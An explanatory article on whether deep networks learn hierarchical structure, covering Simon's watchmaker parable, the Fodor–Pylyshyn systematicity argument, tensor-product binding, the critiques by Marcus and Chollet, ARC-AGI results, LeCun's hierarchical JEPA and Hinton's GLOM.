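# Hierarchical representation in deep learning and whether current architectures can scale to general intelligence

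## What counts as hierarchy, and what the two sides dispute

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks with many layers. Most current systems for language, images and speech use it, including the large language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. Researchers disagree about whether these networks represent the world in levels, as a reader groups words into clauses and clauses into sentences, and about how much this matters. Some think general intelligence (the ability to do the range of cognitive work an average adult can do, including unfamiliar tasks) will stay out of reach until someone finds a scalable way to build such levels in. Others think a network with enough data and computation acquires whatever levels it needs in training.

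The two sides disagree partly because the word "hierarchy" is used loosely. It covers at least three different structures, and the complaint that deep learning "lacks" hierarchy can mean anything from that it is mathematically impossible to that it takes too much computation.

### What training does, and what a transformer layer does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation (such as replacing every negative number with zero) and passes the result to the layer above. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, wrote in his Keras blog post *The limitations of deep learning* that the most surprising thing about deep learning is how simple it is.

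Training a language model goes roughly as follows. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly these are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) If it gives the right word a probability of 0.1, its error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30; at a probability of 0.5 the error would be 0.69. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back from the top layer to the bottom and computes, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Those values together form the gradient. Every weight w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error L:

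w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats over trillions of tokens. Training is "end to end" because one error measure drives the weights in all layers together. Nobody instructs the twelfth layer to find noun phrases. If it comes to do so, that is because finding them made the predictions better.

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, gives each token a vector, which is a list of some thousands of numbers. As the vector passes upward, each layer adds to it. For a token with vector h, one layer computes

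h_next = h + attention + MLP

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The layer computes a "query" from h, and a "key" and a "value" from each position that the token can draw on. It then adds a weighted average of the values to h, giving more weight to values whose keys better match the query. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is". Attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the next word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term comes from a small network that processes each position separately after the attention step. The formula leaves out the rescaling that real models apply to the vectors before each step.

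Each layer adds to h instead of replacing it, so h is a running sum from the first layer to the last, which researchers call the residual stream. The thirtieth layer can therefore directly use what the second layer added, or the original word.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

A hierarchical representation is an encoding that builds larger units from smaller ones and can then use the larger ones as units themselves. The most familiar case is the relation of part to whole. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) gave the example of a book, with its chapters, sections, paragraphs, sentences, clauses and words. He also noted that people who draw a face begin with the outline, then add the eyes and mouth, then the pupils and lashes. Syntax is also hierarchical. In *The limitations of limited context for constituency parsing*, Li (2021) compares "I drink coffee with milk" with "I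 drink coffee with friends". The sentences differ only in the last word, but "with milk" goes with "coffee", while "with friends" goes with "drink". The text doesn't mark this grouping, so the reader has to infer it.

Categories form another kind of hierarchy, based on types rather than parts. A poodle is a type of dog and a dog is a type of animal, whereas a pupil is part of an eye. Each category inherits what is true of all members of the category above it, so someone who learns that all dogs can carry rabies also knows that poodles can, without having come across a poodle with rabies.

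Another kind of hierarchy divides goals into subgoals. A person who has to catch a flight plans to pack, drive to the airport and check in. Driving to the airport is one step in that plan, though it takes an hour and involves hundreds of turns of the wheel. Treating a long stretch of behaviour as a single step is called temporal abstraction, and it lets the traveller compare driving with taking the train before planning the route.

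A system might have one of these without the others. For example, a program could parse every sentence correctly but be unable to plan a trip.

Having many layers does not guarantee any of them. If the attention and MLP terms in a layer are zero, then h_next = h, and a hundred such layers leave their input unchanged. Without the nonlinear operation, two layers with weight matrices A and B compute B(Ax), which equals (BA)x, so a single layer could do the same work. A network can also use its layers for a long calculation that never combines parts into wholes. For example, ten layers that each add one to a counter carry out ten steps, but the result has no parts. A transformer keeps one vector per token from the bottom layer to the top, with no separate place for a phrase. Training determines whether a model represents "coffee with milk" as a unit and, if so, where in the vectors of the three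 words. The lack of a separate place is not evidence that the model doesn't represent the phrase, because a vector with thousands of entries has ample room for a word and facts about the phrase it ends.

### Simon's watchmakers

Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each made up of further subsystems, down to some lowest level. No part needs to command any other. His classic argument for expecting such systems nearly everywhere is a parable about two watchmakers.

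Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and when they stop to answer the phone, any unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one run of 1,000 parts. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, for a total of 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 jobs of ten steps each. If the chance of an interruption at each step is 0.01, the probability that Hora finishes a given job without interruption is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, while the probability that Tempus finishes a watch without interruption is 0.99^1000, or roughly 4 in 100,000.

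Simon concluded that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. The sum is wrong, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, explained to students of computer systems at MIT: Simon used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per finished assembly. The correct method, which Saltzer credits to Tom Leighton, starts from the last part. Adding it takes T = 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and before each attempt the watchmaker must have put together everything that comes before it. The expected number of steps S_k for an assembly of k parts is therefore

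S_k = T + T · S_(k−1), with S_0 = 0,

which sums to S_k = (T^k − 1)/p. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps for a watch and Hora 1,174, so Hora is about 1,973 times as fast.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on p. With one interruption in a thousand steps, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, by the same formula. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, because his 111 jobs take 1,110 steps and Tempus needs only 1,000. How much a hierarchy helps therefore depends on how easily partial work is lost.

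Simon applied the argument to problem solving, using the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will test half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or 5 × 10^19. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 10 × 50 = 500 trials. Each click, like each of Hora's subassemblies, marks finished work that does not have to be redone. Subgoals can help a planner in the same way, but dividing a problem into stages saves nothing if there is no sign of partial progress.

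The paper also discusses description. In many systems, parts interact strongly within a subsystem and only weakly across subsystems, a property Simon called near decomposability. His example was a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided by thin partitions into cubicles, each starting at a different temperature. Some hours later, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Days later, the whole building is at one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change. Using a whole as a unit similarly means replacing many details with one summary value while losing little information.

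How much of the world is hierarchical remains an open question. Simon's definition is broad enough to include a diamond, as a very "flat" hierarchy with an enormous number of parts on one level. He also acknowledged that systems without levels might escape our notice because we cannot describe them. Saltzer gives the weather, the World Wide Web and the chart of who knows whom as examples of large systems with no natural hierarchy, though he notes that Simon counted the last as a hierarchy. Saltzer also lists drawbacks that Simon does not discuss, including the difficulty of finding the right hierarchy among thousands of plausible wrong ones. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers recalled that the notion of hierarchy was challenged once people began to apply complexity theory to organisations and social systems.

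Both sides of the deep learning dispute can use this argument. If much of the world is nearly decomposable, a network that has to predict the world stands to gain from encoding larger units as well as their parts, the rooms as well as the cubicles. An engineer who wants levels in the architecture can take that as a reason to build them in, while one who trusts training can take it as the reason gradient descent will learn them anyway. Both approaches risk settling on one of Saltzer's thousands of wrong hierarchies.

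### Four claims under one slogan

"Deep learning lacks hierarchy" can mean at least four different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. A small example is the task of deciding whether a string of brackets such as (()(())) closes properly at every level.

The strongest claim is that networks cannot represent the structure, so no setting of the weights would solve the task. Establishing this requires a proof, and a single working set of weights would refute it, even if written by hand. A proof must state how deep the nesting may go and how precisely the network stores its numbers, because either can change the answer.

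Someone might instead grant that suitable weights exist but claim that networks cannot learn them by gradient descent from random weights. One successful training run refutes this claim for the task tested, while a failed run is much weaker evidence for it, since a larger network or a different step size might have succeeded.

A more modest claim is that networks could learn the structure, but the ones people train in practice learn a simpler rule that fits the training data equally well, such as one that works for brackets nested five deep but fails at six. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), wrote that deep learning systems "often cannot learn the abstract concepts" that would let them transfer what they know to new situations. Despite the word "cannot", "often" makes this a claim about the systems of the day, similar to Gary Marcus's complaint in *Deep Learning*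 (2018) about generalising beyond the training data. Such claims need experiments on particular trained networks, and they become outdated as those networks are replaced.

The last claim is that networks learn hierarchy too inefficiently. On this view, a network gets the brackets right at every depth that matters in practice, but only after millions of examples, where a person or a different architecture needs a few dozen. The usual measure is sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Showing that a network has learned hierarchy cannot refute this claim, which concerns only how efficiently it learned. Refuting it requires comparing two architectures with the same data, parameters or computation.

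If networks cannot represent a structure, then they cannot learn it and do not learn it. But showing that networks do not learn a structure does not prove that they cannot learn it, and showing that they cannot learn it does not prove that they cannot represent it. The claim that learning hierarchy takes too much data is separate, and it may matter most in practice. If each further level of abstraction required a hundred times more data, the data would run out long before networks reached a theoretical limit.

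### What the experts of 2019 thought was missing

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts between 2019 and early 2020 about the limits of deep learning. More than half worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science; the others were philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists, mathematicians and an engineer. Her questions included what they believed deep learning would never be able to do. Her benchmark was a machine that performs like an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. She compiled a list of 40 limitations from their answers. She chose interviewees for the variety of their arguments, so the list does not indicate how many experts held a given view.

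In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone published an earlier version of the list, with 34 entries rephrased as abilities still to be achieved. One is "hierarchical decomposition", the ability to break tasks and objects into smaller components at several levels. This entry combines goals and subgoals with parts and wholes, which shows how easily people confuse the two in conversation. Grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning have their own entries. So does "scalability", which restates the cost claim. The experts used it to mean coping with new features without disproportionately more data, parameters and computing power.

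Cremer traced the disagreement to five open questions. Two directly concern hierarchy: whether networks form abstract representations effectively, and whether planning over long periods and several levels will emerge if the training environment is complex enough. The other three are how much confidence the networks' record of generalisation deserves, whether they can build compact causal models that explain their surroundings, and whether they must learn by intervening in a real environment.

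Her most useful finding is that the two camps read the same list differently. Pessimists took an item such as grammar, or a representation that keeps the separate factors of a scene apart, as a sign that some essential insight was still missing. Optimists mostly accepted that the gap existed. They thought either that deep learning would close it, chiefly through more data and computation (an expectation that scaling laws quantify), or that the missing item was not essential to intelligence. A capable new model is evidence about the first reply. The second is much harder to test, because finding no hierarchy inside a network does not count against it unless the network also fails at something that matters.

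The list is now dated, because Cremer finished her interviews before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that first made the effects of scale widely visible, in mid-2020. Language models can now do several things on it, such as write grammatical prose, follow the plot and characters of long texts, and answer open-ended questions about images. They can also do mathematical reasoning, which the list defines as finding proofs and following logical deduction, and by 2026 they were producing research-level proofs, some in a form that software can check line by line. Hierarchical decomposition is harder to judge. Coding agents routinely divide a job into subtasks and work through them, but they rely partly on written notes and surrounding software, so their success does not show where the levels of the hierarchy are. Efficient learning still looks like a gap, since models train on far more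 text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Continual learning does too, since most deployed models keep their weights fixed after training.

The pessimists of 2019 were wrong about many gaps, at least where they expected them to last, but it would be rash to assume that the remaining gaps will close too. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* acknowledges that deep learning researchers have proved sceptics wrong before but argues that this doesn't predict the future.

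The fallen entries also test one of the period's theories, though the result is ambiguous. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* and later in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone mapped which abilities would unlock which others. They stressed that the map was their own guess and that no panel of experts had checked it. They placed abstract, discrete, symbol-like representations near its root, and supposed that grammar and mathematical reasoning both depended on them. Models now have both abilities, although nobody built symbol-like representations into them. Either the abilities never needed such representations, or gradient descent produced them.

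## The case that networks need explicit structure

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, contains the best-known argument that thought requires symbols. The argument predates deep learning and was directed at connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and François Chollet later made their own cases against relying on deep learning alone. Marcus wants to combine learned vectors with symbols and variables, and Chollet with a search over programs.

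### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might well know one and not the other, since each entry stands alone. Real speakers' abilities come in related groups, a property they call systematicity, and they hold that thought has it too.

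Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The one they call Classical writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" physically contains "A", and the same rule works for any P and Q, however long. In the network, one node stands for "A and B" and another for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The first node contains "A" only in its label, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

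Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The only explanation on offer is that the two thoughts share the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Representations in a network have no such parts, unless the network implements a Classical machine.
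5. So the mind is not a network, except perhaps in the sense that a network implements the Classical machine.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for people and simple sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge that idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". They had less evidence about animals, but were "prepared to bet" that a creature able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

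Premise 2 is a bigger problem for the Classical machine than it seems. A grammar with the rule "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" yields both sentences about John and the girl. But a Classical machine could also run a grammar with separate lists of noun phrases for subjects and objects, which might allow only one of the two sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage with such a grammar, but this is a finding about children, and symbols alone do not guarantee it. Evolution or learning must have produced the right grammar, and if learning can do that for a Classical machine, it might also find the right weights for a network.

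The case for premise 3 is stronger. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves the girl with three features: "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". Nothing connects "John-agent" to "John-patient", so the network could easily have one and lack the other. The encoding of John as the one who loves has to share something with the encoding of him as the one who is loved.

### Binding roles to fillers

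The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky disputed premise 4. In 1990 he published tensor-product binding, a method that lets vectors share parts without setting the parts side by side. Each role in a sentence, such as agent or patient, has a vector, and so does each filler, such as John. To bind a filler to a role, the method multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, producing a grid. The sum of these grids represents the whole sentence.

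For example, let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the agent role (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). Adding John to the girl without roles gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Binding tells the two cases apart. (The verb would need a role of its own, which this example leaves out.)

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| The girl as patient | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
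| Sum: "John loves the girl" | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Roles swapped: "the girl loves John" | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

Multiplying each row of the sum by the agent vector, number by number, and adding the products recovers the agent in "John loves the girl". The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which together make (1, 2), the vector for John. The same calculation with the patient vector gives (3, 1), the vector for the girl. The recovery is exact because the role vectors are at right angles and have length 1.

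A network can also work on the grid without first separating it into its parts. Multiplying the grid for "John loves the girl" by the matrix with rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96) gives the grid for "the girl loves John", and the same matrix swaps the roles of any other pair. So a process can respond to the arrangement, as premise 3 requires, even though John's vector appears nowhere in the grid.

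A whole clause can serve as the filler in a larger one, but each level of nesting multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, a simple clause takes 1,000 numbers, a clause within a clause takes 10,000, and the next level takes 100,000. Methods that compress the result to a fixed size recover the parts only approximately.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in the same year. They argued that the parts of a tensor product are not really present in it, so they cannot cause anything. They also argued that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when the task was to explain why minds must be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other networks offered as answers to the challenge and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met it.

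*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a "language of thought", they are not an alternative to one. The second outcome would be a problem for a psychologist who wants a rival theory, but it would suit an engineer. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks can implement Classical machines. Even if their argument is sound, it leaves open whether the structure a successful network must contain has to be built in or can be learned through training.

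### Marcus and flat features

Marcus applied this criticism to deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that deep learning finds correlations between features that are "flat", like items in an unstructured list. Without a direct representation of main and embedded clauses, a network has to rely on substitutes such as a word's position, which he thought would prove inadequate. His example was a sentence that begins "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record". The main clause says that the teenager set a record, and the embedded clause identifies which teenager. Position is misleading here because the noun nearest to "set" is "Atlantic", but the subject is "teenager".

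Marcus's remedy involves variables, whose appeal he explained with an invented word, "schmister". A person x is a schmister of y if x is a sister of y and is over the age of 10 but under 21. Because x and y can stand for anyone, a person who hears the definition can immediately apply it to families they have never met. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from a verbal definition. That objection is weaker now, because a chat model can apply a new definition that a user types into its prompt.

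Marcus's flatness claim was mainly about recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. Neither they nor transformers have a tree built in, but a trained network may still encode one. The grid for "John loves the girl" is also a flat list of four numbers, and it still records who loves whom. In a transformer, attention also lets the position of "set" draw directly on "teenager", past the five words between them.

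Marcus's claim that the substitutes are inadequate is therefore a prediction about trained networks. His main evidence was Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments, in which recurrent networks failed on new combinations of familiar commands.

### Chollet's search over programs

In *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction a system can use to deal with a new problem. One groups things by similarity, as when someone who has seen many beetles forms a rough idea of a typical one. The other relies on structure that things share exactly, as when a programmer notices that two functions do the same job and replaces them with one. Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at the first and has "basically no ability" to produce the second.

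Chollet gives the example of sorting. A network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of Python sort a list of any length. He argues that this is because a network fits a smooth curve through its training examples, which suits perception much better than step-by-step logic.

Chollet therefore wants systems that write a new program for each new problem. This approach, called program synthesis, searches through possible programs until one reproduces the given examples. A couple of examples may be enough, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. If a language has 50 basic operations and the solution takes ten of them in sequence, there are 50^10 candidates, or about 10^17. Chollet proposes using a neural network to guide the search. If the network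 could narrow each choice to three operations that always included the right one, only 3^10 = 59,049 candidates would remain.

He also wants the system to save useful routines in a library and treat each one as a single operation in later programs. Such a library would be a hierarchy in the sense of Simon's watchmakers, because once the system has found a ten-step routine, it never has to assemble those steps again.

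As evidence, Chollet points to ARC-AGI, his collection of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up base language models (those without an added reasoning stage) roughly 50,000-fold, but their scores on the first version rose only from 0% to about 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet credits the jump to work done during the test, and he counts a search through reasoning steps written in ordinary language as such work. This is a considerable concession, because it means a language model can recombine what it knows without a separate program-search engine.

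Program search has had some success without any neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger report that their purely symbolic system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. However, ARC Prize's *Results* lists language models above 90% on that benchmark.

Marcus and Chollet both want discrete structure, but they differ on where it should come from. Marcus is content to have programmers write the symbolic part. Chollet regards hybrid systems such as the game-playing AlphaGo as distant precursors of what he wants, because people designed the discrete part. He thinks a general system must efficiently find its own programs.

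### Whether tool-using models are the hybrid

By 2026 the most capable AI systems surrounded a language model with ordinary software, and Marcus claimed that this vindicated him. His main evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code had leaked. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (Marcus, 2026) describes a 3,167-line file at the centre of the agent, with 486 branch points and IF-THEN rules nested 12 levels deep. Marcus calls this classical symbolic AI and concludes that the agent is better because it is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with symbols, and not because of scaling. In a May post on X, Marcus (2026) put the total at 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He also says that code interpreters, tool use and harnesses (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls) are what he had asked for.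 He still thinks that trustworthy AI needs better knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

In a forum thread on Marcus's earlier essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an anonymous commenter objected that, if access to Python counts as neurosymbolic, the big AI companies have been "winning" for Marcus since 2022. Another replied that his real target was the field's leaders, who had long dismissed the need for symbols. Marcus has a good case against anyone who said that a bare network would be enough. But his definition of neurosymbolic AI is now so broad that almost any useful software built around a model would satisfy it. The leaked code also cannot show how much of Claude Code's success comes from the rules and how much from the model. Measuring that would require comparing the same model with and without the rules.

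Chollet has drawn nearly the opposite lesson. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of an interview he gave in March 2026, he thinks coding agents succeed largely because tests show them clearly whether their code works, and that this success does not require greater fluid intelligence. He also distinguishes his own program synthesis from code generation. His lab, Ndea, wants to replace the fitted curve with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, found by a method he calls "symbolic descent". In April the lab described its aim as "an alternative to Deep Learning itself". He puts the chance of success at 10 to 15%.

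Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, support Chollet's doubts about hand-written structure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with a minimal harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls and condensed long conversations. Better memory handling is a more plausible explanation for that gain than symbolic rules, so a harness can raise a score without supporting Marcus's explanation.

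Astra used symbols that it devised itself. Its notes included plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a shorthand that combines each operation with an object and a value. When ARC Prize tested it with a sandbox for running code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. These are close to the on-the-fly programs that Chollet wanted, but a trained language model wrote them without the separate search engine he had proposed.

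The efficiency he demands is harder to judge. With the memory-preserving harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but this comparison doesn't account for what it had learned in training. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Even so, Astra's notes and programs are evidence that a model can produce explicit structure when a problem requires it, without an engineer supplying it for each game.

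## The case that networks need built-in levels of abstraction

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, have each proposed an architecture with levels that a transformer lacks. LeCun's levels are time scales, which would let a system plan a journey without planning every footstep. Hinton's levels are the parts and wholes in an image. Both accept that a network should learn its representations by gradient descent, and neither wants to add hand-written symbols.

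*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that describes a whole agent, with modules for perception, memory, costs and action. LeCun says that almost all of the paper's ideas are old. The agent's central module is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, but not in pixels or words.

### Predicting a summary instead of the pixels

Most of what a camera records is irrelevant or unpredictable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees.

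A model that predicts pixels has trouble even with the movement of a car. Suppose a car reaches a fork and turns left half the time. A pixel on the left-hand road will be 1 if the car is there and 0 if it isn't. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting 0.5, so its forecast shows a grey smear on both roads. A language model avoids this because it can give a probability to every token that might come next. No model could list a probability for every possible image, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30. Video generators that sample one possible future at a time can produce a sharp picture, but they still have to generate details as small as the leaves on a tree.

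LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be a clip of the car approaching the fork and y the clip that follows. One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x, with the help of a latent variable z. The latent variable stands for whatever x does not reveal, in this case which way the car will turn. The prediction error is

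E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures distance. LeCun calls this error an energy. It should be low when y is a plausible continuation of x and high when it is not. Nobody tells the system the value of z, so it uses the one that gives the lowest energy:

F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

For example, suppose the representation keeps only the car's position, in metres to the right of the fork and metres beyond it. The predictor gives (−10, 50) for z = 0 and (10, 50) for z = 1. If the car ends up at (−9, 50), the squared distance is 1 for z = 0 and 361 for z = 1, so F is 1. A clip that showed the car at (0, 50), in the field between the roads, would have an energy of 100. The leaves do not appear in s_y, so they cannot raise the energy. Energies, unlike probabilities, need not add up to one over all possible clips, so there is no need to list the clips.

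### Keeping the representations from collapsing

The easiest way for a JEPA to predict representations perfectly is to make them identical for every input. If both encoders output (0, 0) for every clip, the predictor is always right, and the energy is zero even when a clip of a car is followed by a clip of a wedding cake. LeCun calls this collapse. It can happen because a JEPA learns its own prediction targets, whereas an ordinary pixel predictor's targets come from the data.

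The latent variable can also cause a collapse. If z holds as many numbers as s_y, the predictor can ignore x and copy z, so any clip will match some value of z. To prevent this, z has to carry little information, for instance by taking only a few values.

One remedy for empty representations is to train on mismatched pairs as well and raise their energy. LeCun argues against this because, in the worst case, the number of mismatches needed grows exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers methods such as VICReg, which he developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce. VICReg adds two penalties to the prediction error. One applies when a number in the representation hardly varies from clip to clip, and the other when two numbers vary together and so duplicate each other. Here is how it would treat three ways of representing the same four clips, if the required spread (standard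 deviation) is 1:

| Representations of the four clips | Spread of each number | Covariance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | Too little spread |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | Duplication |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | None |

(In practice VICReg applies the penalties to larger vectors that a small network computes from the representation.)

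The last row avoids both penalties, but its two numbers might represent irrelevant details, such as the weather and the colour of the car. LeCun acknowledges that the design of the encoders and the predictor implicitly determines what the system represents. He suggests also training it to predict quantities that people know matter for the task. So neither a JEPA nor a transformer discovers the right abstractions from data alone.

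### Stacking two predictors

A single JEPA discards detail but predicts at only one level. LeCun argues for more levels using the example of a driver. She can predict her car's path over the next few seconds from the movements of the wheel and pedals. She can't predict its path over the next half hour, because that depends on traffic lights and pedestrians, but she can predict fairly well when she will arrive.

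LeCun therefore stacks one JEPA on top of another. The lower one keeps a lot of detail and predicts the near future. The upper one encodes the lower one's representations more coarsely and predicts further ahead. Engineers could train the levels separately or together, and could add more. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) presents this stack, called hierarchical JEPA or H-JEPA, as the building block of the whole proposal.

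Predicting at the upper level takes less work because the number of possible outcomes multiplies with each uncertain event. If each minute of a 30-minute drive can go two ways, the drive has 2^30 possible courses, or about a billion. Three ten-minute steps with two outcomes each have only eight. This simplification works only if most of the billion courses end in much the same place, which is the same condition as in Simon's near decomposability, where one thermometer per room is enough. If one red light can make the driver miss the last ferry, a forecast that leaves out traffic lights can be wrong about where the trip ends.

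### Planning a journey from the top down

LeCun also wants the upper level to set goals for the lower one. Most methods of hierarchical planning rely on a programmer to define the intermediate actions, and he wants the system to learn them. His example in 2022 was a commute to work, which would go roughly like this:

1. The encoders describe the present situation at each level, for instance as "at home" and "sitting in the kitchen".
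2. The upper predictor tries out sequences of abstract actions and keeps the one that is predicted to end nearest the office: get to the station, then catch a train.
3. "Get to the station" is not a movement the body can make. It becomes a condition for the level below, with a cost that measures how far the commuter is from meeting it.
4. The lower predictor looks for actions that reduce this cost: walk out of the house, start the car, drive.
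5. Further levels divide "walk out of the house" into standing up, walking to the door and opening it, and so on down to muscle contractions lasting milliseconds.

The lowest levels of a plan can't be worked out until local conditions are known. For example, a traveler can't plan at home how to step around a puddle outside the station. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, uses the example of a trip from LeCun's office in New York to Paris. The upper level reduces the distance to Paris, the lower level reduces the distance to the airport, and latent variables represent unknowns such as traffic.

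Planning strictly from the top down can fail. If the car has a flat tyre, no sequence of pedal movements will get the commuter to the station, and that information has to reach the upper level. LeCun suggests optimising the actions at all levels jointly but does not work out how.

LeCun relies on a "configurator", a module that sets up all the others, to divide up complex tasks. He calls it the most mysterious part of the design. He leaves open how it would learn to find subgoals that the agent can achieve, which is a larger gap. The first open question he lists is whether anyone can train an H-JEPA on video at all.

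Four years later, researchers have built much more of the single-level design than of the stack. In his slides, LeCun lists image and video encoders, including V-JEPA 2, which learned from a million hours of video, and robot planners that predict in representation space. He illustrates H-JEPA with a diagram of the Paris trip and closes by asking whether it could model any complex system. Experiments still need to test whether planners with levels do better on long tasks, since the success of a single JEPA does not show this.

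### Hinton's islands of agreement

Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, starts from the problem that a network has a fixed set of neurons but must represent a different tree of parts and wholes for each image. A conventional program can create a node in memory for each thing it finds in a photograph, such as a face, with pointers to nodes for the eyes and mouth. A neural network cannot set aside a new group of neurons for each node, and reserving groups in advance would require one for everything that might appear anywhere in an image.

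Hinton's solution, GLOM, divides the image into patches and gives each patch several vectors, one for each level. No group of neurons stands for the face. Instead, every patch on the face holds the same vector at the level of objects. For a row of six patches down a portrait, the result might look like this, with words in place of vectors:

| Level | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | Patch 6 |
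|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole figure | person | person | person | person | person | person |
| Object | face | face | face | face | shirt | shirt |
| Part | eye | eye | mouth | mouth | collar | button |

The four patches that agree on "face" form an island, which contains smaller islands for the eye and the mouth. The nesting of the islands is the parse tree. In another photograph the islands have different sizes and contents, but the network's wiring is the same.

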